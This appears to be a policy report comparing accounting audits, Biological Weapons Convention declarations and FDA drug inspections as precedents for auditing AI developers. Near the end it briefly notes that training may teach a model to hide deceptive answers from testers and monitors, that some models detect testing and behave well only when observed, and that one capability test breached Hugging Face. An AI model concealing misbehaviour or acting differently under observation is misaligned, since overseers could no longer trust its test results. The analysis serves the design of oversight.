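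People also disagree about whether the paperwork has grown. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls at the member's company in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. PCAOB officials replied that the auditing standard had not changed since 2007, when the board reduced the required work. Both may be right if auditors do more than the standard requires because they fear criticism from the board's inspectors.

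On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed limiting auditor attestation to companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC estimates that this would exempt a further 26.7 per cent of companies (Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). The 19.2 per cent of companies that would still need attestation account for 93.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares, according to the National Law Review. Managers at all public companies would still have to assess their own controls.

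The proposal would thus keep outside checks where investors have the most at stake. However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) notes that even very large companies could go without attestation when they first list their shares. Those companies may have little experience with public reporting.

### Lessons for AI audits

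The internal team and outside auditor in the White House accord have much the same roles as a company's managers and auditor under Section 404. The accounting evidence suggests that governments and customers should take an adverse report on an AI developer seriously but gain only a little confidence from a favourable one.

It also suggests that AI auditors should pay close attention to senior managers' power to override controls. An auditor could examine who can approve a release after a failed safety test, switch off a monitor, or stop the safety team from reporting a problem to the board. Auditors may learn more from this than from checking in detail whether staff completed every form.

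A misleading pass in an audit of controls could do more harm in AI than in accounting. Investors who trust the opinion on a company's controls too much still have some protection, because the auditor also examines the accounts. AI auditors can test a model's behaviour, but nobody has an equally well-established way to audit its overall safety.

Accounting errors also tend to surface eventually. A later audit may find them, or the company may run out of cash that its accounts show it still has. The PCAOB found that 29 per cent of companies with serious restatements had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with 11 per cent of companies in general. A new auditor may notice mistakes that the old one missed, though companies in trouble may also change auditors more often. Once an error surfaces, researchers can look up what the auditor said beforehand, as Radu and Segalin Zanella did.

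AI regulators could create a similar record by requiring developers to publish a correction whenever they learn that an earlier safety claim was wrong. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, an auditor approves the tests, and a user later shows that it can. The developer would include the auditor's conclusion in the correction, so that researchers could work out how often auditors had warned of the problem.

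Such a record would grow slowly if it covered only serious errors. At the 3 per cent yearly rate of serious accounting restatements, the six companies that signed the accord would produce about one correction every five and a half years. Regulators would learn faster if the record also included smaller errors, such as a filter that blocks fewer dangerous requests than its developer claimed, but it would still omit any dangerous ability that nobody had discovered.

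## Declarations without verification under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Its 189 member states are supposed to send each other declarations about their laboratories and vaccine factories every year, but no outsider checks whether the declarations are true. Supporters think the declarations build trust, while critics think they give violators cover.

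### A ban without inspectors

A state that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation, so the second option is of little use against them. The treaty has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A small office in Geneva, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, supports the treaty's meetings and collects the declarations. In 2022 the member states agreed to enlarge it from three staff to four, according to the unit's own background paper (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

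The treaty does not provide for inspectors, and they would have a hard job if it did. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the treaty's central rule bans all relevant materials and technologies unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Whether a state has violated the rule therefore depends partly on its intentions. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines could use the same tanks to grow anthrax for bombs, and an inspector who sees the tanks may not be able to tell which the owner intends. For this reason, some experts increasingly believe that true verification may be impossible, according to Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025).

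### What states declare

In 1986 the member states agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, to reduce doubts and suspicions about their biological work. The declarations at first covered four subjects. In 1991 states expanded them to eight, adding questions about past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. States revised the forms again in 2011 and dropped Form D.

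| Form | What it asks about | What a violator could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A | High-security laboratories and programmes for defence against biological weapons | A secret laboratory, or the real purpose of a declared one |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | An outbreak caused by an accident at a weapons site |
| C | Policy on publishing biological research | Research it keeps secret |
| E | Laws and regulations | Very little, since a state can pass good laws and ignore them |
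| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | A programme that is still running |
| G | Vaccine factories | Other uses of the same equipment |

A state with nothing new to report can say so on a cover page, so a filed declaration may contain very little.

Other member states can read the declarations, but the public can read one only if the state that filed it consents, according to the Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page. A state that files nothing faces no penalty, because the declarations are a political commitment and not a legal duty.

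Many member states do not file their annual declarations. Before 2021, no more than half filed in any year, according to *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* by Shearer, Potter and colleagues. Participation has since improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023, the first total above 100, and 113 in 2024, about 60 per cent of members. By 12 September 2025, 108 states had filed that year's declaration and 81 had not.

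The accuracy of the declarations is much harder to check. No international body is responsible for analysing them. Shearer and colleagues list several problems that have held the system back, including doubts about whether declarations are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many of them. Researchers can count missing forms, but they usually can't tell from a form whether it is false. CBW Events also reports broad agreement that the forms contain too little detail to judge whether a state is complying. Asking for more detail might reduce the number of states that file, but simpler forms would make the declarations even less useful.

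The declarations have a benefit even if nobody else reads them. To fill in the forms, a government has to find out what its own laboratories are doing, and ministries that rarely talk to each other have to share information. This may reveal problems that a government has missed through carelessness, but not a secret weapons programme, which the government running it already knows about.

### The Soviet programme

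The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products but also developed weapons. Biopreparat and military laboratories were part of a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident and said so publicly in 1980, but it could not prove it, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

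The Soviet Union filed a declaration when the first ones were due in 1987. It kept filing while its weapons programme grew, and presented its biological work as peaceful or defensive. The forms did not yet include questions about offensive programmes, so Soviet officials could hide theirs largely by leaving things out.

Western governments learned the programme's size only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The American and British governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government with his account, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their Soviet hosts denied everything, but the experts saw enough equipment unsuited to peaceful research to convince them that Pasechnik was right.

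In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty, and in April he banned it by decree. That year Russia acknowledged offensive work from 1946 until March 1992 in its declaration on the new form about past programmes. American and British officials considered the declaration incomplete because it played down much of what defectors had described.

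That September the three governments agreed on visits to settle their doubts. American and British teams could visit any non-military biological site in Russia, and Russian teams could make similar visits in return. The governments would discuss access to military sites later. Both sides made visits in 1993 and 1994, but the governments could not agree on terms for the military laboratories. The process broke down in the mid-1990s before a Western team had inspected the most important of these laboratories. The United States now accuses Russia of running an offensive programme again, which Russia denies.

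### Did the declarations mislead anyone?

The Soviet declarations probably did little to mislead the American and British governments. Both had suspected the Soviet Union since at least the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and had satellites and spies as well as the declarations. They underestimated the programme until Pasechnik defected, but mainly because the Soviet Union hid it well. It could have hidden the programme just as well without filing any declarations.

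States without large intelligence services and independent scientists had less evidence. Some Western scientists found the story about contaminated meat plausible, especially after Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. Researchers who later visited the city mapped where the victims had been and showed that most were downwind of the military site on the same day. The meat story was a public explanation, not a treaty declaration, but it shows that an unchecked official statement can mislead well-informed people who have no other source.

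A declaration should not change anybody's mind much, because violators can file one as easily as anyone else. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that another state is complying. If 95 per cent of complying states and 90 per cent of violators file a declaration with nothing suspicious in it, such a declaration raises the estimate only to 90.5 per cent. If visits then exposed a third of the violators who had filed clean declarations, a clean declaration followed by a clean visit would raise it only to about 93 per cent. More importantly, the visits would catch 30 of every 100 violators, who would have gone undetected with declarations alone.

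The Soviet case is therefore better evidence that unchecked declarations are uninformative than that they are dangerous. The declarations might have done more harm if other governments had trusted them enough to stop spying. The new form was useful once Russia decided to confess, because it recorded the admission and gave other governments a text to compare with what the defectors had told them. But the pressure to confess came from a defector, the visits that followed and a change of government.

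### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet revelations helped persuade the treaty's members that they needed more than declarations. In the 1990s they began to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The 2001 draft would have created an international organisation and required states to declare the most relevant sites. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of declared sites, and a state could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

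In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. It argued that the protocol would not catch violators, because the equipment for making weapons and medicines is so similar and a violator could work at an undeclared site. It also argued that visits would expose the secrets of American drug companies and the country's biological defence programme. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one powerful state's refusal was enough to end the talks.

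Both objections have some force. Random visits to declared sites would probably not have found a secret laboratory elsewhere, and Iraq had evaded nuclear inspectors by hiding work away from its declared sites. The fear of losing secrets was also reasonable, and Coe and Vaynman find the same fear behind many failures of arms control. But a draft that protected secrets better would be worse at detecting cheating, so someone who insists on both near-certain detection and near-perfect secrecy will reject almost any protocol.

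Supporters replied that the protocol didn't need to catch every violator. A violator would have had to keep its declared sites consistent with their paperwork, prepare staff for visits and move illegal work elsewhere, which would have cost money and increased the number of people who might talk. Supporters also pointed to *managed access*, which lets the inspected state cover equipment or remove papers unrelated to the treaty, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allowed this at chemical plants.

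It is still uncertain who was right. A visit that found nothing wrong at a vaccine factory would have been weak evidence about a country's intentions, and some governments might have read too much into it. But the protocol would also have given states a right to request investigations, which would have been valuable in a case like Sverdlovsk, where outsiders had a specific suspicion and knew where to look. Without the protocol, a violator risked neither a visit nor an investigation.

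### Attempts to add verification since 2022

Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. According to Arms Control Today (2024), one of several events behind this was Russia's accusation that year that the United States and Ukraine were developing biological weapons. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years to cover seven subjects, including declarations, verification and help for poorer countries.

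Progress has been slow, partly because the group also works by consensus. A plan for a special conference in 2025 had strong support until Russia objected, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Members could not agree on an agenda for their annual meeting that December. About a dozen delegations spoke there, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, CBW Events reports.

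By February 2026 there was a clear consensus among the treaty's members that its next review conference, in 2027, should create another working group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted the group to consider only the core bans on having biological weapons and the duty to destroy them, while many others wanted it to cover more. Some states held that verification has to be legally binding to work, and others were willing to combine binding and voluntary measures.

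After the August session, officials calculated that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Agreement was less close than that figure makes it look, because delegates had left many of the hardest questions until last and no state is bound by its consent to a paragraph unless every state accepts the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" if the members failed to agree in December.

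The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in a message to the delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance. Even if the session succeeded, its main result on verification would be a new group to continue the discussion, 25 years after the protocol failed.

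### The American proposal to use AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that ...". This surprised diplomats, because the United States had resisted talks on verification since 2001. Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He thinks AI alone could not make up for the treaty's lack of verification, but he urges other states to use the sudden American interest to strengthen the treaty in other ways.

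*A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary published on the disarmament blog The Trench, is more sceptical. The president spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and his government published no plan. In December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, spoke about the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

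Several of these uses seem sensible. An AI system could compare thousands of pages of declarations with scientific papers, job advertisements and trade records, and identify laboratories that publish research on dangerous germs but have not been declared. This would partly make up for having no one to analyse the declarations.

However, a suspicious pattern is only a reason to look further. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, of which 5 work on weapons, and an AI system flags 90 per cent of those 5 and 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 100 innocent laboratories and 4 or 5 guilty ones. To tell them apart, somebody would have to ask questions, examine records and probably visit. AI could make inspectors more efficient, but the treaty has no inspectors and gives nobody the right to carry out these checks. The system would also have little evidence if a state kept its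 programme out of every public record.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes the more modest proposal of assessing how well countries comply. The assessments would be modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which visiting experts review a country's readiness for health emergencies. Countries volunteer for those reviews, so a similar system would be unlikely to expose a determined violator, but it could help an honest government find out that its laboratories were badly supervised.

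### From declarations to checks on AI developers

An AI developer that publishes a safety framework and announces that it has complied is in much the same position as a state that files a declaration. An outside auditor can contradict the developer, because she can ask for the test logs, repeat some of the tests and notice if something has been left out. The experts who visited Biopreparat's sites learned more about the programme in a few days than other governments had from four years of Soviet declarations.

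Those experts also knew where to look, because Pasechnik had told them. If they could have examined only what Biopreparat declared, its vaccine work might have satisfied them. An AI auditor who can examine only the models and sites that a developer declares could be misled in the same way. This suggests that AI regulators should protect whistleblowers and give auditors the power to investigate their reports.

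AI developers are easier to check than biological laboratories in one important way, because an auditor can give an AI model thousands of test questions and see what it does, while any inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention would have to infer a state's intentions from its equipment. But if the auditor only confirms that the developer ran the promised tests, she will not know whether those tests detect what matters. That problem hardly arises under the Convention because it bans developing biological weapons, so an inspector who found a weapons programme would not need to show that some safety procedure worked.

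Some of the treaty's weaknesses would be easy to avoid. A regulator could publish a list of developers that had filed nothing, make most of each declaration public, and pay a few experts to compare the declarations with other evidence. Developers would then have to worry that someone might read their declarations, and none of these steps requires access to their secrets.

Nearly 40 years of declarations have not led to verification. States have widened the forms, moved them online and filed them more often, but have not given anyone the right to check what they declare. The declarations don't fully explain this. The United States rejected the protocol for other reasons, and Russia has since obstructed much of the treaty's business. Some members see voluntary transparency as a distraction from binding verification, while others see it as a way to test ideas for verification. CBW Events credits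 the treaty with a major part in preventing the widely feared spread of biological weapons, so a ban can be useful without inspections.

People who support weak AI checks as a first step should not assume that stronger ones will follow. Nuclear safeguards improved after Iraq partly because an agency already existed to build on, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention had only meetings at which any member could block a change. Governments negotiating an AI agreement could avoid this problem by creating an inspection body at the start, even with limited powers, and letting a large majority of members extend those powers later. Some states would refuse to join on those terms, but if a government insisted on a veto over every future check, the others would know its position before they relied on its declarations.

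## Drug manufacturing inspections and proof that drugs work

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, drug regulation has plenty of inspectors. It also requires companies to prove that a drug helps patients, which a factory inspection cannot show. For years, though, American factories had to follow manufacturing rules for thousands of older medicines that nobody had shown to work.

### Two separate questions

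*Good manufacturing practice* is a set of rules for making medicines, covering raw materials, equipment, staff training, record-keeping and laboratory tests. Inspectors use these rules to judge whether a factory can make each batch as specified, with the right ingredient at the right strength and no contamination. A *clinical trial* tests whether a drug helps patients by comparing those who take it with similar patients who don't. The trial is a separate check because a factory can make an ineffective drug exactly as specified. Careless manufacturing can also ruin a drug that works.

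Regulators inspect factories because testing the tablets is not enough. The US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in 1,000 were faulty, the batch would contain 2,000 faulty tablets, and the sample would miss all of them about 90 per cent of the time.

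From 1938, American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Pressure to change the law grew after thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it because the company had so little clinical evidence, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

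The US Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* classed a drug as "adulterated" if its factory did not follow good manufacturing practice, and gave inspectors access to the factory's records and processes. The amendments also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug would do what its label claimed. The FDA could refuse a drug for inadequate manufacturing or for insufficient evidence.

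The manufacturing rule applied to all drugs from May 1963. For drugs the FDA had already approved as safe, Congress gave companies at least two years before the agency could withdraw approval for lack of evidence that the drugs worked, though in practice the process took far longer.

### The review of older drugs

In June 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. Thirty panels of six experts spent three years evaluating about 3,400 products, which had about 16,000 approved uses in total. The panels found only 12 per cent of the products effective for everything their makers claimed, and rated 40 per cent of the uses as less than effective.

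The FDA then analysed further data, designed trials where necessary, and fought many of the companies in hearings and in court. By 1984 it had finished almost all of this work and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective. *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, a Wikipedia article, lists 2,225 products as effective, 1,051 as not effective and 167 as undecided. According to Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, the FDA also gave Congress the 2,225 figure in 2016 and explained that it meant effective for at least one use. The FDA also estimated that about five identical or similar products had been on the market for each one reviewed. If that ratio held for the ineffective drugs, patients could also buy about 5,000 other products with no good evidence that they worked.

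This is the closest precedent for checking compliance with unproven AI safety procedures. The panels did not examine how well factories made these drugs, and did not need to, because perfect manufacturing would not have changed any verdict.

When a drug failed the review, the FDA's formal finding was that it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. The drug may still have worked, and some companies may have decided that an old, cheap product wasn't worth a trial. But companies had years to produce the evidence and a strong financial reason to do so, which makes the FDA's final findings fairly convincing.

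The review is also mildly encouraging for supporters of early checks, since about two-thirds of the drugs worked for something. In the earlier example of deterring cheats, checking was worthwhile if a procedure had more than a 29 per cent chance of working, even after counting the harm from false assurance. AI safety procedures would be well above that threshold if they worked as often as the older drugs. They may work less often, because doctors had at least seen whether patients recovered after taking those drugs, while nobody has seen a safety procedure prevent a catastrophe.

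Removing the drugs that failed was slow. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* gives 27 May 2026 as the date of its latest final decision, on tablets that combine oestrogens and androgens. Five proceedings were still open, and companies may keep selling the drugs concerned until the FDA decides. This strengthens the case for letting unproven AI procedures expire by default, before businesses come to depend on them.

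### The CAST trial

Even a drug supported by evidence can harm patients if the evidence is about the wrong outcome. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers and can develop into a fatal rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. Researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early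 because of excess deaths (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*).

Every patient in the comparison had responded to treatment as judged by the intermediate measure, extra heartbeats. A doctor who checked only for those would have concluded that the drugs were working, even though the patients taking them were dying at more than twice the normal rate. Good manufacturing did not protect these patients, because it only ensured that they received the full dose.

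Money may have contributed to the mistake. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an argument by Holman that the drug industry's financial interests had badly biased the evidence. AI developers similarly design and publish many of the measures that others use to judge their models.

The closest counterpart in AI testing is probably the amount of misbehaviour that testers see. Like an extra heartbeat, a deceptive answer in a test is a warning of something worse, and developers can train a model to give fewer deceptive answers. The training may remove the cause or only teach the model to hide the misbehaviour from testers and monitors. A developer could look for signs of hiding by keeping some tests out of training and checking whether the model improves on those too. For common harms, it could also compare the number of real incidents with and without the training.

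*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that medical guidelines extended CAST's result to patients with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial had not studied. Similarly, an AI safety method that backfires in one model might still work in another.

### What factory checks achieve without proof of benefit

Some manufacturing checks, such as testing ingredients for contamination, can save lives whether or not the drug works. In 2022 and 2023, people in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan died from medicines contaminated with diethylene glycol or ethylene glycol. These toxic industrial solvents sometimes replace safe but more expensive ingredients, mainly in children's cough syrups. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* says the deaths confirmed that manufacturers need to test every container of a high-risk ingredient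 instead of relying on the supplier's certificate.

A few AI procedures are like this. Running a dangerous-capability test in an insecure sandbox can itself cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Having an inspector check the sandbox before the test is therefore useful even if the test turns out to be worthless.

Factory checks also make trials more informative. Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover on a drug and 40 per cent on a placebo. Researchers would need about 100 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If half of the drug group unknowingly received tablets with no active ingredient, the group's recovery rate would fall to 50 per cent, and researchers would need nearly 400 patients in each group. With only 100, they might easily conclude that an effective drug did not work. Similarly, researchers who want to know whether a long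 red-teaming exercise prevents incidents have to know which developers really carried one out.

The inspections do find problems. In the year to September 2025, the FDA counted 1,309 inspections of drug factories, including 61 by foreign partners. Only 22 per cent required no action, while 18 per cent found problems serious enough to require official action. Of nearly 10,000 applications that required a factory assessment, the FDA at first turned down about 12 per cent because of concerns about the factory.

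None of this shows that the products help anyone. Some of the factories in the FDA's catalogue make homeopathic remedies, which companies sell in the United States without the agency's approval. An inspector can confirm that a remedy is clean and correctly labelled, but a customer who hears that the factory passed may think the remedy has official support.

A failed inspection can also be misread. The law treats everything a non-compliant factory makes as adulterated, although a particular tablet may be fine. The FDA therefore usually advises patients not to interrupt their treatment. An AI regulator would also have to explain that a breach of procedure doesn't prove a model is dangerous.

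### When the process partly defines the product

Chemists can identify a simple drug such as aspirin by analysing it, but biological medicines, including antibodies and vaccines, are much harder to describe completely. Manufacturers make many of them in living cells, and a small change in the process can alter the product in ways that laboratory tests may miss. American law therefore ties a biological medicine's licence to its factory, which must meet standards designed to keep the product safe, pure and potent.

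An AI model is more like a biological medicine than like aspirin. Researchers can't yet predict how a model will behave by reading its weights, so a record of its training data, code and later changes may be part of the best available description of it. This argument for procedural verification is stronger than the argument from contamination because it applies to all of training, not just a few hazardous steps.

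A biological medicine has usually been through trials before its factory starts routine production. If the manufacturer keeps the process the same, regulators have a reason to think that later batches will work as well as the ones patients received in the trials. An AI developer that follows a training procedure exactly may likewise produce a model that resembles earlier ones trained the same way, but that is reassuring only if someone has shown that the earlier models were safe.

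### Relying on another country's inspectors

The United States and the European Union rely on each other's factory inspections. Their first agreement to do so dates from 1998 but was never fully put into practice, according to the European Medicines Agency's guide *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). A revised version took effect in November 2017. The FDA assessed each EU country's authority separately and recognised the last one for human medicines, Slovakia's, in July 2019, so even these close allies took 21 years to complete the arrangement.

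The FDA and EU regulators built trust by watching each other work. The EU already had a programme in which inspectors from two countries audited the authority of a third. RAPS (2017) reports that the FDA observed 14 of these audits, starting in 2014 with an audit of Sweden's authority by British and Norwegian inspectors.

The text of the agreement, USTR's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, shows what else the trust rests on:

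- **Evidence of competence.** An authority needs legal powers, enough money, trained inspectors and a way to manage conflicts of interest. Each European authority had to send the FDA four inspection reports and the training files of the inspectors who carried them out.
- **Continued checks.** Recognised European authorities undergo an audit every five or six years, which the FDA may observe.
- **Shared warnings.** Each side must alert the other to defects, recalls and falsified products.
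- **A way out.** Either side can reject a doubtful report, inspect a factory itself or suspend its recognition of an authority.

A regulator that accepts another's inspection report relies on its factual findings but can still decide for itself what they imply, and the two regulators don't need identical procedures. Recognition can also be partial. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency accepts only certain kinds of inspection from Malta and Slovakia, and the agreement does not yet cover human vaccines.

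One purpose of the arrangement is to free inspectors for other work. Citeline's *Inspection Data Reveals US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement's Impact On China and India* reports that American and European inspectors were already turning their attention to Asia before the agreement took full effect. Allied countries could similarly divide the auditing of AI developers, which would help if qualified auditors remain scarce.

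The agreement shows that procedural verification can work across borders, but this is an easy case because Americans and Europeans take many of the same medicines and neither government gains a military advantage from a contaminated batch. If one government helps its own factories deceive the other side's inspectors, the other side's only protection under the agreement is the right to stop relying on that government.

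Drug inspections also take place between rival countries. The FDA reported 163 inspections in China in the year to September 2025. Chinese factories presumably accept them because they want to sell to Americans. An AI developer might accept foreign inspectors for the same reason, but a government would have no commercial motive to open to them a military AI project it never intended to sell.

### Where the analogy fails for AI

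AI is easier to inspect than medicine in one respect. Batches of tablets always differ slightly, but copies of a model's weights can be identical, and an inspector can confirm that they are by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. The inspector would also have to check the filters and instructions around the model, which a developer can change without altering the weights.

The larger difficulty is that developers keep replacing their models. The review of older drugs was nearly complete after 18 years, and its results were useful even then because companies were still selling the same medicines. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 as its flagship after about three months. It may therefore be more worthwhile to validate procedures that outlast a model, such as a method of monitoring agents, than to validate the safety of any one model.

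Drugs also have a limited list of uses. The products in the review had about five each, and a company had to supply evidence to add another. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks that its developer never listed, so even good evidence about some tasks is little help in judging the rest.

AI has no natural equivalent of CAST's 1,498 patients either. Researchers can assign users or tasks at random to study common failures, but catastrophes are too rare to study this way. AI tests can also put people at risk who aren't taking part. The 1962 law generally required researchers to obtain patients' consent before giving them an experimental drug, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

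Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, whereas a drug has the same effect whether or not anyone is watching. A manufacturer may still cheat, as PIP did with its implants. An AI inspector may have to allow for a dishonest developer, a hostile government and a model that performs well only under observation, and good manufacturing practice offers no protection against the last of these.
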